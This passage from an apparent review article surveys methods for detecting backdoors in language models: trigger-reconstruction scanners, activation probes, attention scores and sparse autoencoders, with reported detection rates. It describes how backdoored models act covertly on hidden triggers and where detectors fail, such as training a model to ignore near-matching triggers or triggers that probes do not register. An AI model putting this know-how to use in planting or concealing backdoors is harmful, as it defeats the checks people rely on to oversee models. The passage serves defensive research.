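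The first step is to make the model repeat those examples. A chat model's training texts contain markers that show where the user's message begins. Given only the markers that normally precede the message, the model writes one itself, often reproducing a message from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its tokens. In a test, 12 backdoored models produced 6,120 outputs. The training examples that these outputs closely matched most often all contained the trigger.

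Next, the scanner finds recurring strings by grouping the outputs by the sequences of four to six characters they share. It keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

Finally, it puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect. One part of the score uses attention. If the candidate occupies the first X of N tokens, and Ā_ij is the average attention that token i pays to token j, then

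$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{\beta}{X(N-X)}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where β is a constant. This value is low when the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed this with real triggers, whose tokens attend mainly to one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately. A model might also ignore a meaningless phrase, so the score includes two more signs: the output becomes less varied, and it differs from what the model writes without the candidate.

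As in image models, the candidate need not match the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, while other models needed more of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an attacker can reduce this tolerance by training the model to ignore near matches.

According to that analysis, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that flags a fifth of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

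*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a different kind of backdoor. Its trigger is an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, in this case Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a question to answer was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A scanner that looks for recurring strings would therefore have little to find. However, the test used a single sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens, so it doesn't show how the complete scanner would have performed.

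The paper's own detector, which compares activations, ranked that text second of the 512. The texts it ranked first and third were strings of numbers unrelated to the backdoor. Such a ranking is useful if someone reads the top results, but it could not by itself establish that the model has a backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no gradients and, like BAIT, no reference models. The paper reports that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss others, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

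### Recognising a triggered input

A detector can also monitor a model in use and flag inputs that activate a backdoor. Simple methods do this very well, but their scores are not comparable with those of BAIT or CLIBE because they classify inputs to one model rather than whole models. In this field, a probe usually means a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

Reese and colleagues describe such a test on 40 of the models trained for the April 2024 round. For each backdoor, the evaluators collected the model's activations at the last token of many inputs. They divided these into cases where the trigger led to the attacker's output and cases where it was absent or had no effect. The probe for a layer is the difference between the two average activations, and its score for a new activation h is

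$$s(h)=(\mu_{\text{active}}-\mu_{\text{inactive}})\cdot h$$

A high score means h resembles the activations of inputs that set off the backdoor. With the best layer for each backdoor, the median AUC was 0.993 and the mean 0.935. Choosing the best layer on the test data makes these figures slightly optimistic.

The evaluators checked whether the probes were just recognising the trigger's last word by adding that word to the clean inputs. The probes then did no better than chance at the model's input, but their performance recovered within a few layers, and for almost all backdoors the scores levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. The results fell into two groups, one close to 1.0 and the other around 0.8. Backdoors whose output immediately follows the trigger were much easier to detect than those whose output can come at any later point, presumably because the model has not yet begun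 to prepare the later output.

Training these probes requires the trigger, which a defender with a suspect model doesn't know. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes with AUCs above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models, including some trained on generic pairs of texts that did not contain the trigger. A defender could build a probe from generic pairs in advance, but it wouldn't raise an alarm until somebody used the trigger. It can therefore protect a model in use but can't certify one before release. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that need prompts able to activate the backdoor.

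Attention shows the same dependence on the trigger. The TrojAI evaluators compared a clean version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 with two backdoored versions, using five prompts for each trigger word. Each trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. They also found that a backdoored LLaMa-2 model attended strongly to its trigger while answering. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding that prompt tokens attend little to triggers, because Microsoft measured attention from a prompt that followed the trigger. The LLaMa-2 trigger came at the end of the prompt, so only later tokens, mostly those of the answer, could attend to it.

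Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies them to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. The TrojAI evaluators had tried sparse autoencoders on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model and found no feature specific to the backdoor. They had not used knowledge of the trigger to train the autoencoders, and suggest that doing so might help.

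A defender who doesn't know the trigger might instead train a probe to recognise the unwanted behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows how this can fail. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a nine-token Latin phrase planted during pretraining makes the model continue English text in French. Probes trained to identify the language from the activations still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers. The signal to switch was already present, but in a part of the activations that the probes did not measure.
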